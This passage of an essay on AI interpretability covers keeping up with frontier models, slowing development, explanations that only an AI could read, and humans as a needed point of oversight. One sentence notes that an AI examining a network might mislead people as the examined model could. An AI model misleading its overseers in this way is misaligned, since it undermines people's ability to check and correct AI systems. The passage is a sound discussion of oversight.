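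This matters less to someone who wants to explain a particular model. A model released in 2025 doesn't get more complicated, and better AI will keep making it easier to study. Some of what researchers learn from it may also apply to later models, as happened with the finding that Claude plans its rhymes. Keeping up is hardest for anyone who needs to understand each new frontier model before its release.

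People could also slow AI development to give interpretability more time. Amodei argues that export controls on chips might give democratic countries a lead of one or two years in AI, and that they could use part of it to improve interpretability before building more powerful systems.

### Explanations that only AI can read

Lillicrap and Kording suggested that perhaps only a future AI could understand a trained network. For instance, an AI system might produce a catalogue of a billion features and their connections, which no person could read but another AI could search. The catalogue could help people predict what a model will do, and might be enough for an "MRI for AI", but it would not count as an explanation in the sense used here.

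Whether people should rely on an AI's explanation of a network depends on whether they can check it. Mathematicians can accept a computer-checked proof that nobody has read in full, because a fairly small program that people understand verifies every step. No such program exists for explanations of a network. People could test the AI's predictions, but not in every situation. And if they don't understand the AI that reads the catalogue, it might mislead them in the same ways as the model it is examining.

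Narayanan expects people to remain a bottleneck even when AI can do nearly every task that someone can specify, and he thinks this is necessary for people to stay in control. He wants more investment in human understanding and enough points of oversight, though not a person involved in every task. On that view, the time people need to read an explanation and decide whether to believe it is part of the share s that AI can't remove.
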